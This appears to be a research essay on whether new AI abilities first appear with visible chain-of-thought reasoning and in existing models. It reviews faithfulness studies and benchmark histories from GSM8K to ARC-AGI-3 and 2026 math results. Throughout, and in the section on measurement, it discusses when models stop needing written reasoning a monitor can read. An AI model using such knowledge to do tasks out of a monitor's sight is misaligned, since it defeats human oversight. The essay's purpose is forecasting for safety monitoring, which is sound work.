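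This is a recommendation, whereas nostalgebraist made a prediction. It also covers tools and division of labour as well as CoT. But it rests on the same observation that people can reach a given level of ability with either a stronger model or a weaker one that works through more visible steps, and it adds a reason to use the weaker model's potential.

Companies were then spending billions of dollars on larger models. If they spent only millions on agents, and agents turned out to matter, a large unused improvement would build up, and someone could later release it all with a small investment. Christiano called this an overhang and compared it to "dry tinder". In the first case in the table, ability rises gradually from 150 to 155 before the successor adds 3 points. If nobody had worked on the older model, ability would have stayed at 150 for six months and then jumped 8 points without warning,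 to the same final level of 158, once somebody gave the successor a large budget and a good scaffold.

Christiano guessed that speeding up AI by one day through better agents today would slow it by about half a day later, because the easy improvements would already have been made. He was sympathetic to estimates from zero to 0.9 days. He thought the tradeoff might still be worthwhile, since researchers and governments can do more with a day once powerful systems exist.

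### The reply and what happened next

Oliver Habryka, who runs the forum LessWrong, disagreed in the comments. Habryka pointed out that Auto-GPT, the best-known agent of the time, didn't work, and knew of almost no task on which splitting the work into readable pieces beat a well-written prompt. Habryka expected developers to get further by training agents end to end, which means putting the whole system into complicated environments and rewarding it for results. Nobody would design the intermediate steps, and the resulting agents would be hard to audit. Habryka also predicted that CoT would become a less faithful record as models improved and that models would come to do the same work internally.

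Another commenter replied with the example of Voyager, an agent that played Minecraft fairly well by having a language model write code to control the game. The commenter argued that training a model to play would be expensive, so for many tasks someone would first build "some scaffold monstrosity that does it passably well". This is a small-scale version of the existing-model claim. Habryka accepted the example but suspected that scaffolds looked important mainly because outsiders couldn't train the models themselves. He thought that if OpenAI wanted to solve the same problem, it would probably use a lot of reinforcement learning and only a little scaffolding.

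Christiano offered to bet that the gaps between answering at once, using CoT and using tools would keep widening, although CoT would matter less on questions of any fixed difficulty. He guessed that end-to-end training would make "at most marginal differences" to models' performance, and expected models trained that way to keep using steps that at least looked understandable to people.

A year later OpenAI released o1, and Habryka turned out to be right about the importance of end-to-end training. Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) found that on three of four measures of progress, reasoning models brought a one-off jump, followed by a trend two to three times as fast as before. The exception was a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools. The other three consist largely of mathematics and programming, where a computer can check the answers, so progress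 elsewhere may have changed less. It is also hard to say how much more inference compute, heavier reinforcement learning and long CoTs each contributed, because they arrived within the same few months, but "marginal" was still a poor forecast.

Christiano was right about the form of the training. Reinforcement learning rewarded models for correct results, and they responded by writing more. The trained model that Zhang and colleagues studied wrote answers of about 6,500 tokens, twice the length of the base model's, and used "Wait" 5.7 times per answer, compared with 0.3 times for the base model. OpenAI's announcement of o1 showed that accuracy improved with more reinforcement learning and with longer reasoning, and that a tenfold increase in reasoning produced about twice the gain of a tenfold increase in reinforcement learning. End-to-end training had made CoT more valuable, at least for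 problems near the limit of what models could do. Habryka's prediction may still prove more accurate on the separate question of whether the CoT remains a reliable record.

The turn to reasoning models therefore supports the reasoning-first claim but counts against the existing-model claim. On Epoch AI's index, o1-mini scored 6.6 points above the previous record, more than a year's progress at the earlier rate. It used a long CoT, but it had also received new training. The index doesn't show what an older model might have done with a huge budget, and for some tasks many attempts would have closed the gap. However, *On the Interplay of Pre-Training, Mid-Training, and RL on Reasoning Language Models* (2025) reports controlled experiments in which reinforcement learning took models beyond what their base models could do in 128 attempts, but only when the original training had barely covered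 the task and the practice problems were just at the edge of the model's competence. A developer that deliberately trains a model on an unusual skill, with well-chosen exercises, is thus the most likely to produce a capability that no earlier model could have shown.

The answer for existing models also depends on what counts as the same model. DeepSeek-R1 is a new model by the definition used here, because its parameters differ from V3's. But DeepSeek had published V3's parameters, so anyone with enough skill and computing power could have tried similar training on them. Davidson and colleagues count some further training among the ways to improve an existing model. On that broader definition, R1's 6.6-point gain was an improvement to V3, which had been public for less than a month.

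## Does written reasoning matter less as models get better?

Christiano predicted that CoT would add more and more to what models can do, and that it would matter less on questions of any fixed difficulty. Both predictions can be true, even though they seem to conflict, because researchers test them differently. They measure how much CoT adds to what a model can do by looking for tasks that a single model can do only with CoT, and they check whether CoT matters less on certain questions by giving those questions to a series of models.

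### Two ways to measure the benefit

Task-fixed measurement holds a set of tasks T constant and follows the benefit of CoT from model to model. For a model M, the benefit B is

B(M) = accuracy of M on T with CoT − accuracy of M on T without CoT

A model that gets 85% of the tasks right with CoT and 30% without it has a B of 55 points.

Model-fixed measurement holds the model constant and varies the difficulty of the tasks. It uses the two ceilings from the argument about GPT-n, n without CoT and c with it, each now taken as the hardest level at which M gets at least half of the tasks right. The distance between them is the reach R that CoT adds:

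R(M) = c(M) − n(M)

If the levels are lengths of task in skilled-human time, c(M) is the model's ordinary time horizon and n(M) is its no-CoT time horizon.

The table below uses invented figures for three models, each stronger than the last. Each cell shows accuracy without CoT, accuracy with CoT, and the difference in points.

| | Easy tasks | Medium tasks | Hard tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model 1 | 30% → 85% (+55) | 5% → 20% (+15) | 0% → 0% (0) |
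| Model 2 | 85% → 98% (+13) | 30% → 85% (+55) | 5% → 20% (+15) |
| Model 3 | 98% → 99% (+1) | 85% → 98% (+13) | 30% → 85% (+55) |

On the medium tasks, B rises from 15 to 55 and then drops to 13, because Model 1 is too weak to reason its way to most of the answers and Model 3 can give most of them without reasoning first. B falls from the start on the easy tasks and only rises on the hard ones. A benchmark that mixed the three levels equally would give 23, 28 and 23. So CoT could seem to lose or gain value across the same three models, depending on which tasks are in the test.

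In each row, the model gains 55 points from CoT on the hardest tasks it can mostly do. Model 2 gets at least half of the easy tasks right without CoT and at least half of the medium ones with it. Model 3 does the same one difficulty level higher, so R is one level for both. The example assumes that R stays constant. In reality, R might grow or shrink, and nobody could tell which from the medium tasks alone.

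### The experiment behind davidad's chart

The chart that davidad posted is a task-fixed measurement from *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain of Thought Reasoning*, by Tamera Lanham and colleagues, almost all of them at Anthropic. They wanted to know whether a model's CoT leads it to its answer or whether the model would have given that answer anyway. They chose eight multiple-choice tests on which they expected reasoning to help, and ran most of their experiments on a 175-billion-parameter assistant model whose CoTs averaged about four sentences.

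| Test | Content | Without CoT | With CoT | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AQuA | algebra word problems | 28% | 43% | +15.3 |
| LogiQA | logic questions from China's civil service exam | 42% | 43% | +1.0 |
| TruthfulQA | questions that invite common misconceptions | 59% | 63% | +4.4 |
| MMLU | exam questions on 57 subjects | 68% | 71% | +3.8 |
| HellaSwag | choosing how a text continues | 71% | 66% | −4.7 |
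| OpenBookQA | elementary-school science | 82% | 84% | +2.7 |
| ARC Challenge | harder grade-school science | 88% | 90% | +2.3 |
| ARC Easy | easier grade-school science | 96% | 96% | +0.8 |

This is a rough comparison with the model held fixed, since one model took all eight tests. The model gained most from CoT on the test where it scored lowest without CoT, and almost nothing where it already got 96% right. But a low score doesn't guarantee a gain. CoT barely helped on LogiQA, where the model had plenty of room to improve, and it lowered the score on HellaSwag.

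For the chart, Lanham and colleagues used a series of assistant models with 810 million to 175 billion parameters. They recorded how often each model gave the same answer with and without CoT. The complement of that figure is the share of answers that change when a researcher removes the CoT:

D(M) = questions in T that M answers differently with and without CoT ÷ all questions in T

The model with 13 billion parameters changed its answers more often than the one with 175 billion on seven of the eight tests. On all of the tests but AQuA and LogiQA, it changed them more often than any other model in the series. Models below 13 billion parameters gained little or no accuracy from CoT, and Lanham and colleagues suspected that they weren't yet capable enough to use it. The rate of changed answers rises and then falls with model size, as it does on the medium tasks in the invented table. The peak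 of 13 billion is also the lower end of the range davidad gave.

D and B measure different things. Suppose CoT turns a share r of the answers from wrong to right, a share w from right to wrong, and a share v from one wrong answer to another. Then

D = r + w + v, while B = r − w

The two measures can differ widely. When the researchers cut the largest model's CoTs short, its answers changed more often on LogiQA than on any other test except AQuA, even though CoT had raised its accuracy there by only 1 point. Most of the changes must have cancelled out or replaced one wrong answer with another. Still, D and the gain in accuracy peaked at the same model size on four of the eight tests.

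The eight tests differ in subject as well as difficulty, so Lanham and colleagues added a task whose difficulty they could control. They asked the models to add 2, 4, 8 or 16 numbers, each with two or three digits, and to write out the total instead of choosing it from a list. They left out the two smallest models, which didn't reliably reply with a whole number. Larger models changed their answers less often on every kind of sum, and models of any one size did so more often on the harder sums.

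In the addition results, larger models seem to depend less on CoT for the same kind of sum, but any one model seems to depend on it more as the sums get longer. The second result needs some caution, because a model that can't add sixteen numbers with or without CoT will rarely give the same wrong total both times. D can therefore be high on sums where CoT doesn't help.

### Size or skill?

Before they ran the comparison, Lanham and colleagues suspected that larger models might rely less on chain of thought because they can already predict the answer confidently without it. Larger models are more accurate on these tests, so a chart that appears to show the effect of size may instead show the effect of accuracy.

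Some of that effect is unavoidable. If a model answers a share a of the questions correctly without CoT and a share b correctly with it, it must answer at least a + b − 1 correctly both times. On ARC Easy, both shares are 96%, so the model gets at least 92% of the questions right both times. Each question has only one right answer, so CoT can change at most about 8% of the answers. On AQuA, the shares are 28% and 43%, so the formula gives a negative number and sets no limit. A model that is very good at a test will therefore have a low D, however much its CoT matters on hard questions.

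In *the case for CoT unfaithfulness is overstated*, nostalgebraist explained the result with a question any adult can answer: which language do people most commonly speak in Paris? Someone who answers "French" and then explains why didn't use the explanation to find the answer. Many test questions are like this for a capable model, which has worked out the answer after a single pass and then states it in both its CoT and its final answer. As models improve, more of the questions in any fixed test become this easy.

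Lanham and colleagues concluded that a CoT tends to influence the answer only in models with a certain level of capability on the task, and not in more capable ones. They suggested that people who want reasoning that really explains the answer may have to use a weaker model than the best one available, especially for easy tasks. By the same logic, the best model should need its CoT on tasks it can barely do, so the paper is compatible with nostalgebraist's reply to davidad.

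A researcher could separate the effect of a model's size from that of its skill by comparing a large and a small model at points in training when they score equally well. Forecasters would have little use for the result, though, because developers build larger models to get better ones.

### The same test on other models

Lanham and colleagues tested one family of models from one company. In *Chain-of-Thought Unfaithfulness as Disguised Accuracy*, Bentham, Stringham and Marasović (2024) repeated the comparison with three families that anyone can download. They used Llama 2 models with 7, 13 and 70 billion parameters, FLAN models with 77 million to 20 billion, and Pythia models with 70 million to 2.8 billion.

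The Pythia models seemed to reproduce the original pattern, with D rising as the models grew and then falling again. But only the Llama 2 models and the largest FLAN model did better than random guessing on every test, so it was unclear what the Pythia result meant. Bentham and colleagues found that weak models often favour one answer letter. A model that always picks A gives the same answer with and without CoT, so it looks like a model too good to need it. It would also get full marks on the version of TruthfulQA used, where the right answer is always A.

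To correct for this, they shuffled the answer options and asked each model again, without CoT. Let S be the share of questions on which a model picks the same letter with and without CoT, and N the share on which it picks the same letter before and after the shuffle. The corrected score is S/N. If a weak model has a favourite letter and both S and N are 90%, its corrected score is 1. A strong model may also have an S of 90%, but it changes its pick when the right answer moves to another letter. With four options, the right answer keeps its letter only a quarter of the time, so N is about 25% and the corrected score is 3.6.

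After the correction, the rise and fall in the Pythia models nearly flattened out. The early part of the rise had mostly reflected small models' tendency to pick certain answer letters. In Llama 2 the downward trend remained, and larger models still changed their answers less often. CoT began to matter less at about 1 billion parameters in Pythia before the correction and somewhere below 7 billion in Llama 2, so there is no reason to treat 13 billion as a threshold for models in general.

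The addition results were less clear than the earlier ones. If larger models rely less on CoT because the sums are easy for them, reliance should peak at a smaller model size for two-digit numbers than for three-digit ones. In Llama 2, it peaked at 13 billion parameters for both. Bentham and colleagues noted that three model sizes may be too few to reveal a difference.

Their most important result is that the corrected score closely follows accuracy. Across all the models and tests, accuracy with CoT accounted for 74% of the variation in the corrected score, compared with 2.5% for the original one. This is partly arithmetic, because an accurate model has to change its letter when the right answer moves, which lowers N. Still, the finding agrees with the limit of a + b − 1, so a count of changed answers mostly reflects how good a model already is at the test.

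Bentham and colleagues concluded that researchers shouldn't use this count to judge whether a CoT is faithful. Whether people can trust a CoT as evidence is indeed a separate question. They also suggested that capable models may have stored in their parameters the information a CoT would otherwise supply, which would fit what He and colleagues later saw in deeper networks.

### Tests on which CoT adds little

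Two well-known studies found that CoT adds little on many tests, and people could easily read them as evidence against the reasoning-first claim.

*To CoT or not to CoT?* (Sprague, Yin and colleagues, 2024) searched 4,642 papers from three 2024 conferences and found 110 that compared CoT with direct answers, with 1,218 comparisons between them. CoT raised scores by an average of 14.2 points in symbolic tasks, such as sorting words or finding the shortest path through a network. It raised them by 12.3 points in mathematics and 6.9 in logic. In all other subjects together, models averaged 56.8% with CoT and 56.1% without it.

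"To CoT or not to CoT?" then tested 14 models on 20 sets of questions and found the same division. The gain from written reasoning reached 66.9 points on a set of school mathematics problems, but there was little or none on common sense and reading comprehension. On MMLU, as much as 95% of the gain came from questions where either the question or the model's output contained an equals sign.

A few sentences of reasoning did little for questions that depend on knowledge or on a feel for language, so c(M) would barely exceed n(M) on such tasks. Easy questions alone cannot explain the lack of a gain in the other subjects, because an average of about 56% leaves plenty of room for improvement.

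The results don't show how much a long CoT adds for a model that has learned to use one. The models mostly wrote a CoT because they were prompted to, and the study appeared in the same month as o1. Sprague and colleagues called for moving beyond prompts, for example to models with more training in using CoT. They also separated planning a solution, such as turning a word problem into equations, from carrying it out. CoT mainly helped with carrying it out. On problems that can be written as equations or logical formulas, an existing model does better with a simple scaffold that passes its written plan to a solver program than with CoT alone.

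In the second study, a Wharton School report titled *The Decreasing Value of Chain of Thought in Prompting*, Meincke, Mollick and colleagues (2025) tested models on GPQA Diamond, a set of 198 doctorate-level multiple-choice questions in biology, physics and chemistry. They asked each model every question 25 times with an instruction to answer directly and 25 times with an instruction to think step by step.

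Among models without built-in reasoning, step-by-step thinking raised average accuracy by 13.5 points for Gemini 2.0 Flash and 11.7 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The smallest gain, 4.4 points for GPT-4o-mini, could have been chance. Step-by-step thinking also made some models less consistent. The share of questions that Gemini 1.5 Pro got right in all 25 attempts fell by 17.2 points. This is a serious drawback for a product that needs to be dependable, but it matters less for finding out whether a model can do a task at all.

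Reasoning models gained much less from the instruction. Accuracy rose by 2.9 points for o3-mini and 3.1 for o4-mini, and fell by 3.3 for Gemini 2.5 Flash, while responses took 20% to 80% longer. The title of the report invites the conclusion that CoT is losing its value. But an instruction to answer directly doesn't switch off a reasoning model's built-in reasoning. Meincke and colleagues were therefore comparing

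(built-in reasoning + an extra instruction) − built-in reasoning

whereas B is the accuracy with reasoning minus the accuracy without any. He and colleagues came closer to measuring B when they erased the CoTs of reasoning models. The Wharton figures show that asking a reasoning model to reason is now mostly a waste of time. They contain no information about how the model would do if it couldn't reason in writing.

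### How much eleven recent models need their CoT

A 2026 experiment did stop recent models from reasoning. Dhoot, in *cot monitoring still only breaks on simple tasks*, tested 11 models from six families, including GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.8, four versions of Gemini and several models that anyone can download. The tasks were small puzzles whose answer is always one of a few letters. For each model and each kind of puzzle, Dhoot calculated

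need for CoT = accuracy with CoT − accuracy when forced to answer immediately

This is B again, but Dhoot measured it separately for five kinds of puzzle at three levels of difficulty each, so the results can also be read with the model held fixed. In one kind, the model finds the remainder when the product of two long numbers is divided by 4. In another, it applies the same rule to a number several times. In one example, it starts with x = 3 and replaces x with the remainder when 83x + 15 is divided by 97. It does this three times, getting 70, 5 and then 42. Dividing 42 by 4 leaves a remainder of 2, which stands for the letter C. Harder versions repeat the rule five or eight times. The other three kinds involve arithmetic with letters, looking up a position in a scrambled sequence, and eliminating options that break a stated condition.

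The need for CoT depended on both the model and the puzzle. Almost every model could solve the elimination puzzles without CoT, but OLMo3-32B and gpt-oss-120b needed it. Most models needed CoT for the multiplication puzzles, but Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 did not. The need didn't simply rise with difficulty, since accuracy without CoT was roughly the same at all three levels within each kind of puzzle.

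This seems to contradict the simple picture in which every model has one ceiling without CoT and a higher one with it, but the puzzles may partly explain the result. The remainder of a product after division by 4 depends only on the last two digits of each number, so a model that uses this shortcut will find multiplication puzzles with five-digit numbers no harder than those with three-digit numbers. Repeating a rule more times does require more sequential steps, but a model that is already guessing after three repetitions cannot do much worse after eight, so its accuracy stays flat there too.

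The effect of difficulty is clearer when researchers control it more directly. *The Kinetics of Reasoning* (2025) trained some small transformers to solve symbolic tasks of adjustable complexity by giving only the answer, and others to write a CoT first. CoT generally improved performance, but the size of the improvement depended on the task's complexity.

The puzzles were also too easy for models using CoT, nearly all of which scored close to 100% on everything, with a few lapses on the longer repeated rules. If accuracy with CoT is always 100%, the need for CoT is just 100% minus the accuracy without it. Dhoot therefore learned a good deal about what each model can do without CoT, but c(M) was above the hardest level for nearly every model, so the experiment cannot show how far CoT extends any of them.

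The figures depend somewhat on how one counts missing answers. Dhoot's main results leave out runs where the model gave no answer. If those runs count as failures, some models appear to need CoT more, because they often gave no answer when forced to reply at once. For Gemini 3.5 Flash on the longest repeated rules, counting them as failures makes the measured need negative, because the model often ran out of tokens before it finished reasoning.

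Differences between kinds of puzzle are a more lasting problem for the model-fixed picture, because a single n(M) assumes that all models find the same tasks hard. Each model has a separate ceiling for each kind of task, and these ceilings don't rise together. The reasoning-first claim requires an older model's c to be at least as high as its successor's n, and this has to hold separately for every kind of task. It held for the multiplication puzzles, since the weaker models could solve with CoT what Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could solve without it. But a favourable average across many tasks could hide an exception, which would matter a great deal if the task were dangerous. A developer who has shown that one model needs its CoT for a certain attack therefore hasn't shown that the next model will need it.

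### Which measurement answers which question

Task-fixed measurement is the right way to find out when a particular task stops needing CoT. Evaluators can measure the lead time for a task that worries them by testing every new model on it with and without CoT.

In the invented table, Model 2 is the first to get at least half of the medium tasks right with CoT, and Model 3 is the first to do so without it, so the lead time is one year if developers release one model a year. Evaluators need to look at both accuracies as well as the difference between them, B, because B is close to zero both before any model can do a task and after models no longer need CoT for it. There is no danger yet in the first case, but in the second a model could do the task without writing anything for a monitor to read.

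Model-fixed measurement is the right way to find out how far CoT extends what the newest model can do, and therefore whether people are likely to first see the next capability with written reasoning or without it. Lanham and colleagues' addition problems come closest to this kind of test, and the results suggest that a given model depends more on CoT as the sums get harder. However, none of these studies measured R across successive generations of models. They show that CoT comes to matter less on tasks that models have mastered, but leave open whether it adds more or less than it used to at the limit of what models can do.

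Even a constant R would not guarantee a constant lead time. The older model in the GPT-n argument has n = 40 and c = 60, so R is 20. The hardest tasks it can do will stop needing CoT when a later model reaches n = 60. That will take two years if developers raise n by 10 points a year, but only six months if they raise it by 40.

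## Have abilities in mathematics and puzzles appeared first this way?

Mathematics and puzzles provide the best public record for testing both claims, because people can check the answers and often know what each attempt cost. The reasoning-first claim depends on whether success with CoT came first in each case. The existing-model claim depends on whether the first model to succeed had already been released.

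### School mathematics

In October 2021 OpenAI published GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of simple arithmetic. Each answer is a single number, so it is easy to ask a model for the answer alone. OpenAI's best result, 55%, came from GPT-3, which was then more than a year old. The company had trained it further on written solutions, and a second network picked the best of 100 attempts at each problem.

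The following year, Jason Wei and colleagues at Google showed that the extra training was unnecessary. They put a few worked examples into the prompt, and Google's new PaLM model solved 56.9% of the problems, compared with 17.9% when the examples gave only answers. Takeshi Kojima and colleagues then dropped the examples and added "Let's think step by step" to each question, which raised the score of a version of GPT-3 that OpenAI was already selling from 10.4% to 40.7%.

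The evidence from mathematics and puzzles largely supports both claims. Models solved these problems with written reasoning first, and much of the ability was already present in a model on sale. Some models continued to need written reasoning for years. In 2024, Sprague and colleagues found that it raised one model's score on GSM8K by 66.9 points, so that model can have solved at most a third of the problems without it.

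### The o3 preview

Each puzzle in ARC-AGI-1 shows a few pairs of coloured grids, before and after some change. The solver has to work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. Most people find this easy. *ARC Prize 2025* (2026), a technical report from the nonprofit that runs the test, reports that two human testers scored 97% and 98%. GPT-3 scored 0% in 2020, and GPT-4o scored 5% in 2024.

On 20 December 2024 the nonprofit ARC Prize published *OpenAI o3 Breakthrough High Score on ARC-AGI-Pub* (2024), which reports the results of an unreleased OpenAI reasoning model now known as o3 preview. The model scored 75.7% at $26 per puzzle and 87.5% at about $4,560 per puzzle. A person could be paid roughly $5 per puzzle to do the same work.

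The cheaper o3 run made 6 attempts at each puzzle and the expensive one made 1,024. Dividing the tokens by the attempts gives about 56,000 tokens per attempt in both runs, so the extra compute went to more attempts, not longer reasoning. Using about 172 times the compute raised the score by 11.8 points, or a little over 5 points for each tenfold increase. The cheaper o3 run scored about 70 points higher than GPT-4o.

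This strongly supports the reasoning-first claim, since no model came close without a long chain of thought. But it counts against the existing-model claim, because o3 preview was new and OpenAI had trained it on 75% of the test's public training puzzles. ARC Prize concluded, "You couldn't throw more compute at GPT-4 and get these results."

That is probably true of just running GPT-4 for longer, but a scaffold had already raised the score of its successor, GPT-4o, a good deal. In June 2024, about a month after GPT-4o came out, Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research had it write roughly 8,000 short programs for each puzzle. The scaffold kept the programs that correctly turned each "before" grid into its "after" grid. This method solved about 50% of a public set of puzzles and 43% of the set that o3 preview later took. So a scaffold raised an existing model's score from 5% to 43%, and the further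 rise to 76% came with a new model.

The puzzles also suit search unusually well. ARC Prize noted that simply enumerating possible rules had solved up to half of them years earlier, and that a large ensemble of low-compute competition entries could now score 81% on a separate hidden set. Those entries were built only for this test, so they are little evidence for or against either claim about general models.

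The o3 that OpenAI released in April 2025 was a different model from the one it had demonstrated, according to ARC Prize's *Analyzing o3 and o4-mini with ARC-AGI* (2025), and scored 41% at its low reasoning setting and 53% at medium. In December 2025 GPT-5.2 Pro reached 90.5% at $11.64 per puzzle, about 1/390 of the price of the expensive o3 run. OpenAI had therefore demonstrated the ability, at high cost and in an unreleased model, almost exactly a year before people could buy it cheaply.

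### The 2025 Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad has six problems, each worth seven points, and requires full proofs. In July 2025 OpenAI and Google DeepMind each announced that a model had scored 35 of 42 points, enough for a gold medal. The Decoder attributes OpenAI's contest wins that year to a system that included an unreleased reasoning model.

Within a week of the contest, Yichen Huang and Lin Yang had used Gemini 2.5 Pro, which Google had made public months earlier, to produce proofs for five of the six problems. Their scaffold had the model write a proof and improve it, then had the same model check it strictly and list every error and gap. The model then revised the proof and checked it again. The scaffold accepted a proof only after it had passed several checks in a row, and abandoned it if serious faults persisted.

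Without the scaffold, Gemini 2.5 Pro earned only 31.6% of the points, even with the best of 32 attempts selected for each problem. Huang and Yang later got correct solutions to five of the six problems from Grok 4 and GPT-5 with the same scaffold, which suggests that the method did not depend on anything specific to Gemini. Their first version was less independent than the laboratories' results, though, because it gave the model a hint about which method to try on two of the problems, and they judged the proofs themselves, whereas the Olympiad's own markers graded Google's.

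Taken strictly, the claim that the ability appeared first in an existing model fails, because OpenAI announced its result a few days before Huang and Yang announced theirs. But Gemini 2.5 Pro could evidently have produced their result in June if someone had built the scaffold then. For a company testing a model before release, that matters more than who announced first.

The reasoning-first claim also holds for proofs, but almost inevitably, because a proof is itself a chain of reasoning. Even a model that starts writing the proof immediately can read its earlier lines as it goes. "Without CoT" therefore has almost no meaning for a task whose answer runs to several pages, though it is clear for a task like GSM8K, where the answer is one number.

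### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3 replaces the grids with small turn-based games. The player gets no instructions and has to discover the controls, the rules and the goal by acting. Anthropic's Opus 4.8 took the lead in about June 2026 with a score of 1.5%, using more than $10,000 of computing, according to ARC Prize's *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3, Score*. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 99.9%.

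That score depended on the scaffold. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* describes two setups. In the standard one, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The adapted one uses OpenAI's features for preserving the model's hidden reasoning between moves and condensing long conversations.

| Reasoning effort | Standard setup | Cost | Adapted setup | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
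| None | 35.2% | $49,791 | 96.7% | $23,457 |
| Low | 17.5% | $38,166 | 98.0% | $21,298 |
| Medium | 38.6% | $48,090 | 98.4% | $19,285 |
| High | 54.8% | $40,705 | 99.9% | $18,817 |
| Maximum | 62.7% | $26,098 | 98.6% | $17,332 |

In the standard setup, Astra's score rose from 17.5% at low effort to 62.7% at maximum. In the adapted setup, effort hardly affected the score. The adapted setup was also cheaper at every effort level, because its scaffold let the model remember its earlier reasoning instead of working out the rules again after each move. The scaffold therefore raised the score while reducing inference compute, although people often discuss the two together. The gap between the setups remained in November, when GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100% on the adapted setup and 70.3% on the standard one, as Zvi Mowshowitz reported in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (2026).

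The 96.7% with no reasoning effort fits the reasoning-first claim less well than any other result in this record. Astra clearly didn't need to deliberate at length before each move. But we probably can't conclude that the ability appeared with and without written reasoning on the same day, in the same model, with a lead time of zero. That would require "none" to mean that Astra played without CoT. Even at that setting, a model can write text along with its moves and read it on later turns, and this was the most expensive of the adapted runs, so Astra was processing a great deal of text. The game also works as a memory, because each move changes a board that the model sees on its next turn.

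An older model might have done it with the right scaffold. When the test came out in March 2026, a scaffold built at Duke University raised an existing Claude model's score on one variant of a game from 0.25% to 97.1%, Particle News reported. This result came about six months before Astra and supports the claim that new abilities appear first in existing models, but one game reveals little about the others. OpenAI also ran its older GPT-5.6 Sol, which had scored 7.8% on the standard setup, with retained reasoning and condensed context. The Decoder reported OpenAI's claim that Sol then beat Anthropic's Opus 5. The gap between Sol's 7.8% and Astra's 99.9% therefore reflects a new scaffold as well as a new model. On the standard setup, Astra scored 62.7%, which is still far above Sol's 7.8%.

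### Open problems in 2026

The strongest evidence against the claim that new abilities appear first in existing models comes from research mathematics. In May 2026 OpenAI published an AI disproof of the Erdős unit-distance conjecture, a famous problem in geometry. The company found it while evaluating an unreleased model, according to OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* (2026). On 28 August it began training another internal model. By 21 September that model had solved the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize problem and more than 100 other long-standing problems, according to OpenAI's *Advisory Group on Mathematics and Artificial Intelligence*.

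On 6 October OpenAI released 372 results from an internal model. Almost all came from a single agent given a single prompt, rather than from an elaborate scaffold, according to Slashdot's *OpenAI Unleashes Hundreds More Math Results Upon a Field Already In Shock* (2026). The results included a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns how closely computers can approximate the answers to hard problems.

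Ten days later, new models refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH). The hypothesis concerns 3-SAT, a problem with n on-off switches and a list of conditions on three switches each. The task is to find out whether some setting of the switches meets every condition. Trying them all takes 2ⁿ steps, and ETH said that no method could do fundamentally better: the exponent would always grow in proportion to n. The new algorithms run in time

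2^O(n · log log n / √(log n))

Here the exponent grows more slowly than n, because log log n / √(log n) shrinks towards zero as n increases, though very slowly. With logarithms to base 2, and ignoring the constant hidden in the O, the factor is 4/√16 = 1 for 65,536 switches, so there is no saving. It falls to 6/√64 = 0.75 only at 2⁶⁴ (more than 18 billion billion) switches. The result overturned a 27-year-old assumption in theory but made no practical problem easier.

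Both refutations came from new internal models. Novaknown's *Anthropic's AI-written ETH Proof Was Checked by Copies of the Same AI* (2026) reports that Anthropic's model and OpenAI's each found a faster algorithm on 16 October. OpenAI credited an internal system, as Popular AI's *Did OpenAI just break a fundamental rule of computer science?* (2026) also notes. Anthropic's model used 14 million output tokens and no human input. In its expensive run, o3 preview had used about four times as many tokens, 57 million, on each coloured-grid puzzle. The newer model could therefore do far more with each token, and a huge budget doesn't explain its refutation.

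No published run appears to show an older public model finding the refutation by itself, at any budget. The closest case is an 18-page elementary proof by Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass, which Cook (2026) described in *An elementary refutation of ETH* a month after the announcements. Mazor and Pass used the public version of Astra extensively to explore constructions and formalize their sketches, but the main ideas were their own. They also already knew that ETH was false, which is a large hint because someone who believes a hypothesis has little reason to spend months looking for an algorithm that would refute it.

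An older model might not gain a new ability just by reasoning for longer. *LongCoT*, a benchmark of 2,500 problems in subjects from chemistry to chess, tests whether models can reason coherently over tens or hundreds of thousands of tokens. The leading models could do each step on its own, but when the benchmark came out, GPT-5.2 solved only 9.8% of the problems and Gemini 3 Pro 6.1%. Small error rates are enough to produce such scores. A model that gets 99.77% of its steps right and never corrects a mistake will complete a 1,000-step chain correctly only 10% of the time.

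Public models have had some successes too. In March 2026 the computer scientist Donald Knuth wrote that Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic had released three weeks earlier, had just solved an open problem he had been working on for several weeks (reposted in Willison, 2026). Astra was also already very good at mathematics when it went on sale. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports a score of 98% on FrontierMath Tier 4, a set of research-level problems. Astra could quite possibly have found some of the 372 results if someone had asked it first.

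But the laboratories usually try open problems on their models before outsiders do. OpenAI tests its models on open research problems during development, so an unreleased model tries many of the problems that mathematicians care about most early on. Once it solves a problem, the models on sale can no longer be the first to solve it. This favours new models even where older ones could have solved the same problems.

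### The score so far

| Ability | First shown by | Reasoning-first claim | Existing-model claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| About 55% on GSM8K, 2021 | GPT-3 with extra training and a verifier | Holds | Holds, if extra training counts |
| 43% on ARC-AGI-1, June 2024 | GPT-4o in Greenblatt's scaffold | Holds | Holds |
| 76% on ARC-AGI-1, December 2024 | o3 preview, unreleased | Holds | Fails |
| Olympiad gold, July 2025 | Unreleased models, with Gemini 2.5 Pro days behind | Holds, but could hardly fail | Narrowly fails |
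| Knuth's problem, March 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6, three weeks after release | Holds, but could hardly fail | Holds |
| Nearly 100% on ARC-AGI-3, September 2026 | GPT-6 Astra, on release | Unclear | Fails, except on one game |
| Refutation of ETH, October 2026 | Two unreleased models | Holds, but could hardly fail | Fails |

The claim that new abilities appear first in existing models held up best when someone had just invented a way of using models, such as putting worked examples in the prompt or searching through thousands of programs. It mostly failed when a new model was already much stronger before anyone outside the company that developed it could build anything around it.

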